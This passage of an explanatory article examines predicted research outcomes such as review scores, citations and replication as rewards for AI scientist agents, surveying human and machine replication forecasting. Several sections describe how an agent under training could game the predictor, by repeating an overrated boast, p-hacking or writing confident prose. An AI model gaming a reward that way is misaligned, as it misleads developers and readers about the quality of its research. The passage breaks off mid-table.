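# Predicted research outcomes as reward for AI scientist agents

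## How a forecast of a paper's success can serve as a reward

An AI scientist agent is a language-model system that carries out research itself, from the idea through the experiment to the written paper. Suppose such an agent finishes a paper. Any citations will take years to accumulate, but the agent's developers want to improve the agent this month. They can have another language model forecast the paper's citation rank in seconds and use that forecast as the agent's reward.

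The observed outcome of a piece of research is what happens to it, such as whether a conference accepts it, other researchers cite it, or a second laboratory replicates its result. The predicted outcome is a forecast of this, available as soon as the agent stops work. An outcome predictor is the model, market or group of people that makes the forecast.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, typically takes from several hours to over 15 hours to produce a paper. Sakana AI also built an automated reviewer, a language model that reads a paper and returns review scores or an accept/reject decision, to grade papers in bulk without exhausting human reviewers. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains one agent to review papers and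 another to answer reviews, proposes placing a trained reviewer inside an AI scientist system as a fast quality signal.

### Five outcomes and their delays

| Outcome | When it becomes known | What it costs to observe | Who or what can forecast it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review score | Weeks to months after submission | Hours of work from each of several experts | Automated reviewers, other researchers |
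| Acceptance | Months after submission, longer after a rejection | The same reviews, plus an editor's decision | Automated reviewers, models trained on past decisions |
| Citations | Over years, with no final count | Almost nothing except the wait | Models trained on older papers' citations |
| Replication | Years later, and for most papers never | A new study | Expert surveys, prediction markets, models |
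| Experimental result | When the experiment ends: an hour for a small computation, months or years for a trial | Computing time, materials or participants | Specialists, models that read the experimental plan |

Journal review alone can take most of a year. *Nature* took seven months to accept the paper by Lu and colleagues, from 8 July 2025 to 11 February 2026. Acceptance also depends on the venue. In 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 32% of submissions to its main programme, while the workshop to which Lu and colleagues sent their system's papers accepted 70%. A forecast of acceptance therefore means little without a named venue. The pool of reviewers has also not kept pace with the number of publications, which the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that studies research credibility, estimates grew from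 just under 4 million a year in 2000 to over 10 million in 2024.

Citations are easy to count, but a paper can keep gaining them indefinitely. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's impact as its expected citations summed over all future years, though in practice they have to use a finite horizon. They note that some papers with high potential get few citations at first and become influential later. A short horizon labels those papers as failures, and a predictor trained on these labels will learn to give similar work low scores.

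Replication means testing the same claim on new data. Researchers usually count it as a success if the new test finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Of the five outcomes, it is the hardest to obtain. In *The SCORE Project* (2019), the Center for Open Science called for collaborators on a large US-funded replication programme in the social sciences. It allowed about a year for a first round of replications, ending in April 2020. The full results came out in April 2026 in Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues' *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, which covered 164 of 1,500 eligible papers. Those papers dated from 2009 to 2018, so some authors waited well over a decade for a result.

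Replication is even harder in laboratory biology. From 2013 to 2020, Errington, Denis and colleagues tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, as they report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021). The organisers had budgeted $25,000 to $35,000 per study, but the actual cost was closer to $40,000, according to Grens in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks*. IFP, a Washington think tank, observes that a biomedical replication typically costs much less than a new study, but for nearly all papers nobody pays for one. This is one reason people began forecasting whether results would replicate. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that collected crowd forecasts for more than 6,000 claims, partly to decide which expensive replications to run first. Such projects often use a prediction market,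 in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price can be read as a probability.

A developer may not need a forecast when experiments are quick to run. The more open-ended version of The AI Scientist caps each experiment at one hour, so the agent sees the result before it writes the paper, and a developer could reward the measured result directly. A forecast is more useful when the experiment is a clinical trial or an expensive training run, or when the agent has far more ideas than it has the budget to test.

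The five outcomes also measure different things. Review scores, acceptance and citations measure how other people receive a paper. Replication and experimental results come closer to measuring whether its claims are true, but still do so imperfectly. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can share the same confound or faulty measure, in which case the effect will replicate even though its interpretation is wrong. An agent could get better at one outcome and worse at another.

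### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, because it is in effect a rule for choosing outputs, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. An outcome predictor is called a reward model when its scores are used as rewards to train a policy.

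GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a widely used algorithm for this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a model on mathematics problems. In research, one round of GRPO goes as follows.

1. The developers give the policy a prompt, for example a published paper and a request for a follow-up idea. The policy samples a group of $G$ different outputs.
2. The outcome predictor scores each output, which yields rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
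3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. An update to the policy's weights makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

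Then the next prompt comes, and the loop repeats, often thousands of times.

If the predictor gives four drafts review scores of 6.3, 6.1, 6.1 and 5.5, their mean is 6.0 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are +1.00, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. The update pushes the policy towards the first draft, slightly towards the middle two, and strongly away from the last.

Now suppose the scores had been 9, 7, 7 and 1. The mean is again 6, the standard deviation is 3, and the advantages are exactly the same. GRPO can therefore give the same advantages to a group with one disastrous draft as to a group of four about equally good drafts whose predicted scores differ by a few tenths. If those tenths are noise, or a reaction to phrasing, GRPO still updates the policy as strongly as it would for the larger gaps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a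 related bias in tasks with right and wrong answers, where questions that the policy nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, have a small standard deviation and so produce larger advantages.

The subtraction also removes any error that the predictor makes equally on every draft. If it overrates every draft by one point, the extra point cancels, and the policy learns what it would have learned without the error. The policy's learning depends on how the predictor orders the drafts within a group and on the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores.

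The predictor can compare ideas instead of scoring them. Tong and colleagues, whose reward model learned from citation counts, have it compare every pair of ideas in the group and use each idea's share of wins as its reward. Four ideas require six comparisons. If the wins produce a strict ranking, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These values are the same whether the ideas are all excellent or all poor.

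GRPO can train the predictor too. Tong and colleagues first train their judge on pairs of published papers, with a reward of 1 when it picks the one with more citations and 0 otherwise, so the reward comes from an observed outcome. They then use the judge's predictions to reward a second model, which proposes ideas that are unpublished and so have no citations to count.

That gap matters more as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may stop being good enough to supervise a policy that has changed, and addresses this by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the policy. In mathematics one can check those samples against known answers, but the label for a new research paper is a citation count or a replication that lies years away. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a model trained to forecast the citations of rejected papers, has the same problem. Its reward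 relies on citations that have already arrived, so using the method on new work would require a substitute signal.

Generating full papers as rollouts would also take a lot of agent time. The model in *DeepSeekMath* produced 64 outputs for every question. At 15 hours per paper, even eight papers would take 120 hours for a single prompt, before any scoring. Tong and colleagues' policy writes only a title and an abstract, so a group of rollouts is quick to generate, but the reward model has to judge research that has no results.

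### Training and selection

A developer can use the same score without training the policy, by asking for several drafts and keeping the one with the highest forecast. The policy then doesn't improve from one task to the next. The AI Scientist does something similar during its experiments. At the end of each stage, a language model reviews the branches of work so far and picks the most promising one to continue from.

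Choosing among drafts and training on the predictor's scores have different results when the predictor has a weakness. Suppose it overrates any abstract that contains a certain boast, and the policy writes that boast in one draft out of 1,000. Picking the best of four drafts puts the boast into at most about 0.4% of the chosen papers. In training, every draft with the boast tends to earn a positive advantage, so the update makes the boast a little more common, and the next groups contain more of it to reinforce. After enough rounds, it could be in every paper. So a predictor that is good enough for choosing among drafts may not be good enough to train on, and testing it on papers from humans or an untrained policy will not reveal the problem.

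### How to measure a predictor

Studies of forecasting report several measures, and they can disagree about the same predictor.

- AUC is the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that puts the accepted paper first in 80 of 100 pairs, each with one accepted and one rejected paper, has an AUC of 0.80.
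- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the predictor classifies correctly. On the 2017–2024 ICLR papers that Lu and colleagues used as a test, a rule of rejecting everything is right 65% of the time, yet its balanced accuracy is only 50%, since it catches every failure and no success.
- The false positive rate is the share of true failures that the predictor calls successes. If it accepts 20 of 100 papers that the conference rejected, the rate is 0.20.
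- The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails; always answering 50% scores 0.25.
- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 20%, about one in five replicates.

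A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If 55% of a set of claims replicate, a forecaster that answers "55%" every time is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is about 0.248, just under the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, and its AUC is 0.5, the same as chance. Used as a reward, it would give all four drafts the same score, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

For GRPO, the ordering of outputs matters more than calibration, because a constant error cancels within the group. Calibration matters when someone acts on the probability itself, for instance to decide whether a claim merits a $40,000 replication. A high AUC can be misleading. Researchers normally compute it over papers on many subjects, where a predictor can do well by recognising fashionable topics. During training, the predictor has to rank drafts that answer the same prompt, where the topic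 may hardly vary, so its AUC could be much lower. The false positive rate also matters, because a policy under training can drift towards bad papers that receive high scores.

### Why the question matters now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds that Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, did none of it fully on its own, and that the estimate is based on about 15,000 sampled tasks. Claude itself rated how automated those tasks were, so here too a model replaced a human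 grader.

If agents produce research faster than people can review it, and far faster than anyone can replicate it, developers will be tempted to grade papers by forecasting their success. Whether they should depends on how well people and machines can make these forecasts, and on what an agent learns when the forecast is its reward.

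## How well people forecast replication

The largest test of human forecasts of replication comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that also produced Tyner and colleagues' replications. The Department of Defense uses social science to design plans and guide investments, and DARPA wanted a score for how far to trust each research claim. SCORE's teams collected forecasts from 2019 to 2022. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers in 62 journals. Two teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, gathered forecasts from people, and three more built automated systems. The Center for Open Science coordinated replications of a small subset of the claims, so the forecasts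 could be checked against the results.

### What the forecasters had to predict

Tyner and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Of the claims, 151 (55%) replicated. Counted by paper, the rate was 49%.

The two rates differ because some papers had several tested claims. The rate by claim weights every claim equally, while the rate by paper weights every paper equally and divides that weight among its claims. Suppose one paper has ten tested claims, of which eight replicate, and another has a single claim, which fails. The rate by claim is 8 out of 11, or 73%, and the rate by paper is the average of 80% and 0%, or 40%. In SCORE the rate by claim is higher, so papers with more tested claims must have tended to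 do better. Which rate is better depends on whether claims from the same paper succeed and fail together. If they always do, ten claims carry no more information than one, and the rate by paper is right. If they are independent, each claim should have equal weight, as in the rate by claim.

The success rate depends more on the definition of success than on the weighting. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 proposed criteria and found success rates from 29% to 75%. Effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A claim can therefore replicate in the sense that forecasters had to predict, even if its effect is much smaller than the original paper reported.

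### Replication Markets

*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes the first team's method. The team ran monthly rounds of about 300 claims each from mid-2019 to mid-2020. In the first week of a round, participants privately estimated each claim's chance of replicating. Over the next two weeks, they traded contracts that paid out if the claim replicated. The website showed them a summary of the claim, its key statistics and a link to the full paper.

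With so many claims, a trader might find nobody to trade with. The team therefore used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and moves its price after each purchase. It follows a logarithmic rule. A trader who moves the price from $p_0$ to $p_1$ ends up with

$$b\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{ points if the claim replicates,}\qquad b\log_2\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{ points if it fails.}$$

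In the project's opening markets, which concerned replication rates for whole fields, $b$ was 100 and each trader started with 100 points. With the same settings, a trader who moves a claim's price from 50% to 75% gains 58.5 points if the claim replicates and loses all 100 if it fails. If the trader believes the chance is 75%, the expected gain is about 19 points, which is more than they would expect from stopping at any other price. Traders therefore do best, on average, by moving the price to the probability they believe.

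This only works if the bets settle, and the team expected replications for only about 5% of the claims. Traders who guessed which claims those would be could ignore the rest. *Replication Markets*, the project's own account, describes a payoff rule that corrects for this. If a claim has probability $p_i$ of being selected for replication, the market multiplies its payoffs by $1/p_i$ when it is selected and pays nothing when it isn't. At a 5% chance of selection, a winning contract pays 20 times as much, but only one time in 20, so on average it is worth the same as a contract that is certain to settle.

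Even the claims that did get a replication would take a year or more to resolve, and the team worried that people would lose interest. So it also paid monthly prizes for the survey forecasts, using a method that needs no replications at all. From the other participants' forecasts, the method constructs a stand-in for the true outcome and estimates how often this stand-in is wrong. It then corrects each person's score for those errors. Let $S(p,o)$ be the Brier score of forecast $p$ when the outcome is $o$, let $s$ be the stand-in (1 or 0), and let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be its error rates when the true outcome is 0 and 1. The corrected score is

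$$\frac{(1-e_{1-s})\,S(p,s)-e_s\,S(p,1-s)}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

Suppose the stand-in for a real replication is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the claim would replicate, and someone forecasts 80% for a claim that would. The corrected score is −0.16 when the stand-in is right and 0.84 when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04, the same Brier score the forecast would get from a real replication.

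The method also estimates the stand-in's error rates from the crowd's forecasts. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the method could underestimate how often the stand-in is wrong, and people could win prizes for sharing the mistake. A developer who rewards an agent with forecasts and never runs a replication has the same problem.

Before the first claims were posted, 226 people, four-fifths of them academics, forecast the overall replication rate. Their average forecast was 49%, the same rate Tyner and colleagues later found when counting by paper. Their forecasts of the differences between fields were less accurate. They expected economics to have the highest rate, at 58%, but economics was one of the fields with more than 20 replicated papers, and none of those fields had a rate above 49%. They also expected newer papers to replicate more often, but Tyner and colleagues found no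 significant effect of publication year.

### repliCATS

The second team used small-group discussion, following the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) that Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) describe in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*. Working alone, each participant first reads the claim and the paper, then gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the chance that the claim will replicate. The group, usually four to seven people with a facilitator, then sees and discusses everyone's numbers and reasons, and each person privately submits a revised estimate. A formula combines the revised estimates, so members don't have to agree and a forceful speaker can't impose a verdict. The simplest formula is an average; others give more weight to people who offered a wider range of reasons or narrower bounds. The public dataset,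 *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes the results of 38 such formulas.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot in which 25 participants in five groups judged 25 claims that other projects had already tried to replicate. Discussion lowered the average Brier score by 0.03. Of 625 individual estimates, 254 improved after discussion, 121 got worse and 250 didn't change. The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 84% of the claims, with an AUC of 0.94.

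Those two figures are probably too good. The replication results were already public, and most participants were psychologists at a conference on improving psychology. The organisers left out ten claims that had been in the news and asked anyone who was sure of an outcome to stay out of the discussion, but participants may have half-remembered other results. Fraser and colleagues also advise caution about the result.

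### The test on 37 replications

SCORE tested forecasts against outcomes that nobody could look up. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared both teams' forecasts for a corpus of 3,000 papers with the results of only 37 independent, high-powered replications.

| | Median AUC (range) | Median accuracy (range) |
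|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

Accuracy is the share of claims that the forecasters classified correctly. The Center for Open Science's announcement reports success rates of 76% and 78%, which are the tops of the two ranges and come from the best-performing metric. The medians are a fairer guide because nobody could have known in advance which metric would do best.

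The ranges also leave out the sampling error that comes from having only 37 outcomes. A standard 95% interval runs from about 57% to 85% around 73% accuracy, and from about 52% to 81% around 68%. If roughly half of the 37 claims replicated, the interval around an AUC of 0.76 is about 0.60 to 0.92. The data are therefore good evidence that people beat chance, but almost no evidence that one method is better than the other.

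When a claim that replicated was paired at random with one that failed, the forecasters rated the replicated claim as more likely to replicate about 76% of the time (an AUC of 0.76).

The task would be harder in training, because a pair of drafts wouldn't always contain one that would replicate and one that wouldn't. Suppose an agent writes two drafts per prompt, and each draft independently has a 50% chance of replicating. In about 50 of 100 pairs, both drafts would have the same outcome, so there would be no right order. Forecasters with an AUC of 0.76 would order 38 of the other 50 pairs correctly and 12 wrongly. GRPO would still reinforce one draft and discourage the other whenever their forecasts differed, so only 38 of the 100 updates would favour a draft that replicates over one that doesn't.

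### Earlier and later markets

Robin Hanson, an economist, first suggested betting on scientific results in his essay "Could gambling save science?". Dreber and colleagues (2015) tried it on a large replication project in psychology. Camerer and colleagues followed with experimental economics (2016) and with social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018), and Forsell and colleagues (2019) with another set of psychology studies. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled all four in *Predicting replicability*. Two more studies have appeared since: *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) and *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026).

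| Study | Findings tested | Replicated | Average market forecast | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues (2015) | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2016) | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2018) | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| Forsell and colleagues (2019) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| All four, from Gordon and colleagues | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |
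| Holzmeister and colleagues | 26 | 54% | 59% | – | – |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 64% |

SCORE's 73% and 68% are similar to the pooled results. The markets also did slightly better than the surveys in the pooled data, but the difference in the share of correct predictions could easily be due to chance.

In every row the average forecast is higher than the share that replicated. A constant excess would cancel in GRPO, but it matters for anyone who uses 50% as a pass mark. In the pooled data, the markets were much more reliable when they predicted failure than when they predicted success. Only three of the 31 findings they expected to fail replicated, while about a third of those they expected to replicate failed. The markets had expected 25 of the 53 failed findings to replicate, a false positive rate of 47%. For the surveys it was 62%. Some of the failed findings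 may still be true, since two of the four projects used samples that could miss a real but smaller effect.

The weakest result of the series comes from Chandrashekar and colleagues' 28 replications of classic findings in social psychology and decision-making. Each trader had $50 to bet. Market prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69. The correlation was 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second round of 16, which shows how unstable correlations from so few studies are. The markets' Brier score was 0.22, compared with about 0.245 for answering "57%" every time. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts work better as a complement to replications than as a substitute.

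Holzmeister and colleagues tested a more modest use of forecasts, called a decision market, in which the forecasts determine which studies are replicated. They had 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments from one journal. The traders knew that the organisers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. Without the random picks, a bet on a study in the middle could never pay, so traders would put money only on studies they expected to end up at an extreme. As in Replication Markets, the payoffs on the random picks rose in proportion to the odds against selection.

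Ten of the top 12 studies replicated (83%), against four of the bottom 12 (33%). The groups are small, and their 95% intervals overlap (52% to 98% and 10% to 65%). The correlation between price and outcome was 0.505, but the design inflates that figure by leaving out most of the studies that traders were unsure about. This is still encouraging evidence that human forecasts can sort papers by how likely they are to replicate, which would help a developer who has many finished papers and money to replicate only a few.

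### What forecasters go by

Much of the information in these forecasts may come from the original study's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. In the pooled data, 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher one. These rates imply that a rule predicting success whenever the p-value is at or below 0.005 would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) also finds that simple statistical rules do nearly as well as the markets. Market prices do contain some additional information, since they correlate with outcomes at 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value categories.

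The plausibility of a finding also helps people predict whether it will replicate. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave short descriptions of 27 well-known findings to people without a doctorate in psychology. Their predictions were right 59% of the time from the description alone, and 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. The higher figure is about the same as that of the researchers' surveys in the pooled data, although the sets of studies differ.

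The repliCATS participants saw each study's sample size, effect size and statistical test, and wrote down their reasons. Wintle and colleagues found that the more accurate participants gave a wider variety of reasons and more often mentioned effect size and reputation, such as that of the research field. This was exploratory work on 25 people, so the results are only suggestive. Fraser and colleagues worried about two other influences, a study's importance and its writing style. Either might correlate with replicability in some literatures but be unrelated to it in others. Their protocol therefore asks about clarity, plausibility and similar qualities separately, so that participants can give those opinions without including them in the forecast. An agent that writes its own papers has full control over their style, though it can't control the reputation of its field.

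Expertise has mattered surprisingly little. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) compared forecasts that beginners and experienced researchers made using the repliCATS procedure with the results of 29 new replications. Beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and the experienced group 61%, which was not a significant difference. Neither result is impressive, because 19 of the 29 claims replicated and always predicting success would have been right 66% of the time. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for the experienced group, both too weak to rule out chance. The preprints had not been peer reviewed and dealt with a new subject, so they resemble an AI agent's drafts more closely than classic psychology papers do.

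Marcoci and colleagues also describe two earlier forecasting failures. In one, researchers who had written on average about 90 papers forecast five replications in preclinical cancer research. They were right only 30% of the time, because most expected success and none of the five replicated. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports the other, from another DARPA programme, whose 22 tests checked whether established theories held in new settings. The markets and the surveys each predicted half of the results correctly, no better than coin flips.

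### Human forecasts as a reward

People are too slow and too expensive to supply the reward in a training loop. A repliCATS group of five needed just under 30 minutes per claim, or about two and a half person-hours. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per prompt. Forecasting that many would take about 160 person-hours, and a training run has thousands of prompts. A round of Replication Markets took three weeks. A developer could use such forecasts to choose among a few finished papers, or to train a faster predictor, which would reproduce the forecasters' optimism as well as their skill.

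Either use still needs real replications. Markets need some to settle bets. The $1/p_i$ rule keeps the incentives right with very few, but each trader's winnings then depend mostly on which claims are selected. Developers also need replications to check whether the forecasts are accurate on an agent's papers, and the human record is limited. The studies above with separate outcomes, from Dreber and colleagues to SCORE and the COVID-19 preprints, include a little over 220 replications in total. Nearly all of them come from the social and behavioural sciences, while most AI scientist agents work on machine learning. In 2020, the *Replication Markets* team proposed similar markets on AI research, partly to relieve overloaded conference reviewers.

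The forecasters also had an advantage that a reward model would lose. Researchers wrote these papers for journals, years before anybody traded on their claims, and gained nothing from a high price, whereas an agent rewarded with the price would gain from it directly. The p-value rule, for example, worked in a literature where 0.05 was the usual threshold for publication. An agent can get its p-values below 0.005 by collecting more data, which makes its claims more likely to replicate, or by running many analyses and reporting the one with the smallest p-value, which doesn't. The two can look alike in the finished paper, and none of these studies tested whether forecasters can tell them apart.

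## How well machines forecast replication

Human forecasts are too slow and expensive for a training loop, but a program can score a paper in minutes. Researchers have been trying since at least 2019 to build one that forecasts replications as well as a crowd of experts does, and the first results were encouraging.

### Early models

In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 131 replications in psychology and economics, of which 56 had succeeded. They recorded as many features of each study as they could, including the sample size, effect size, p-value and whether the finding was an interaction (an effect of one variable that depends on another). They also recorded features of the paper, such as its length, citations and number of authors. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees.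 Each tree splits the studies repeatedly, for instance by a sample size cutoff and then by whether the finding is an interaction.

The team registered forecasts for Camerer and colleagues' 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before anyone had repeated them. The model predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly, with an AUC of 0.73. That is similar to the markets' record across all four earlier projects, but the market predicted 86% correctly on these 21 experiments. Always predicting success would have been correct for 62%, so the model got only two more experiments right than that.

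The most useful features were the original p-value, the effect size and a measure of statistical power calculated from them. Only 8 of 41 interaction effects replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings. Some of the weaker features would be easy to manipulate. For example, longer papers replicated less often, and Altmejd and colleagues warned that scientists could shorten their papers to improve their scores without improving the science.

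Yang, Youyou and Uzzi predicted replication from a paper's text rather than its statistics. According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), they first used two million abstracts to build a numerical map of which words appear together in scientific writing. They then trained a model on the text of 96 psychology papers, 60% of which had failed to replicate. The model predicted the outcome correctly 65% to 78% of the time on hundreds of other papers. Uzzi suggested that authors unintentionally reveal their doubts about a result in their prose, but the team couldn't tell which patterns the model was using.

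A later version, trained on 388 replicated studies, estimated the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicates in the model's training data. Duplicates can lead to a model being tested on papers it was trained on. They may not have mattered much here, since a retuned version trained on cleaned data reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the original. More seriously, the model's scores correlated with features of style, such as the number of nouns and of named people, places or organisations. Style differs between journals and subfields, so the model may partly have learned where a paper came from.

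Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, tested whether a study's wording predicts replication after controlling for its topic, authors, design and statistics. In 299 studies, wording alone predicted replication with an AUC of 0.70, the same as the other features combined. Using both raised the AUC only to 0.72. Studies that replicated tended to have detailed, confident descriptions, while those that failed tended to be vaguer and more positive. This is good evidence that wording helps predict whether human papers replicate, but wording is less useful for rewarding an agent, which can learn to write detailed, confident prose about any result.

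### What p-values can do alone

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) presents a much simpler model that does about as well as the markets using only the original studies' test statistics. The model uses the spread of these statistics across a field to estimate how large the field's true effects tend to be, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. It then estimates the chance that a finding with a given p-value will replicate by averaging the chances for each true effect that could have produced that p-value.

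Suppose half of the effects in a field are zero, and the other half are large enough that a study has an 80% chance of detecting them. A p-value of exactly 0.05 is about 2.4 times as likely to come from a real effect as from a zero one, so the effect has a 71% chance of being real. A replication of the same size would succeed with a probability of 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.025, or about 57%, where 0.025 is the chance that a zero effect comes out significant in the right direction. In the three fields that Vu and Faridani studied, small effects are much more common, and the corresponding probability of replication is only 10% to 25%.

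On 70 findings with market prices, the model's Brier score was 0.216 and the markets' was 0.220. The difference is negligible, and the markets were better on the experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (0.190 against 0.217). But the model needed no experts and needed replications only to check its forecasts, so it is a baseline that any more elaborate predictor should have to beat.

### SCORE's machines

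SCORE funded three automated systems alongside its human forecasts: Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, the University of Southern California and the company TwoSix Technologies led the teams, according to the Center for Open Science. In Synthetic Markets, programs traded with one another in a prediction market. The other two systems used methods such as interpretable features, reasoning over networks of linked facts, and analysis of a paper's argument.

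*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams designed all three systems to predict the experts' assessments. The systems matched the spread of human judgments modestly well, but they failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, was slightly more positive about SCORE's attempts at machine prediction. He told Zimmer (2026) of the *New York Times* that he saw "some kind of signal", but that it was far too weak to use on its own.

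The teams had a practical reason to train models to imitate experts, because SCORE had forecasts for thousands of claims but replications of only a small subset. But such a model adds its own errors to the experts'. In the pooled markets, prices correlated with outcomes at 0.58. If a model's scores correlate with such prices at 0.5, and the model has no other information about the outcome, its scores will correlate with outcomes at only 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29. The model can smooth out random noise in individual forecasts. Unlike a model trained on outcomes, though, it can't detect mistakes that the experts share, such as their optimism, because it is trained to reproduce them.

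### Bots and people in one market

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) trained the trading bots on 402 real replication outcomes and then let people trade alongside them. Each bot starts from one training paper, described by 41 features such as its statistics, authors and journal. The bot trades only on papers that resemble its training paper, buying "will replicate" contracts if that paper replicated and "will not replicate" contracts if it failed. During training, profitable bots survive and produce slightly altered copies.

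A paper unlike any in the training data may therefore attract no trades. Penn State reported that an early version scored only about 68 of 192 papers, though it was about 90% accurate on those. As a reward model, that version would have left most drafts without a reward.

In April 2023, 97 researchers took part in 12-hour prediction markets on 30 claims, five from each of six fields. The replication results were not yet public. Bots traded on every claim, both alone and with people, and people also traded without bots in three of the fields.

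When the bots traded alone, all 30 final prices fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted success every time. Of the 30 claims, 17 (57%) replicated. According to a review on PREreview, a market that never predicts failure is hard to distinguish from a constant forecast, so beating it is weak evidence that adding people helps.

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets mostly matched or outperformed the bots. They compared average absolute errors, a measure that rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a 60% chance of replicating, a forecast of 60% has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.40. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. Calculated from the published prices, it is 0.249 for the bots and 0.246 for the mixed markets. Forecasting 57%, the overall replication rate, for every claim would also have scored 0.246, so neither market beat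 that baseline on these 30 claims.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The best test of machine forecasts so far is the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), an open competition with three rounds. Teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method, including language models, and train it on hundreds of earlier replications. They submitted a probability that each claim would replicate, without access to the outcomes.

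| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
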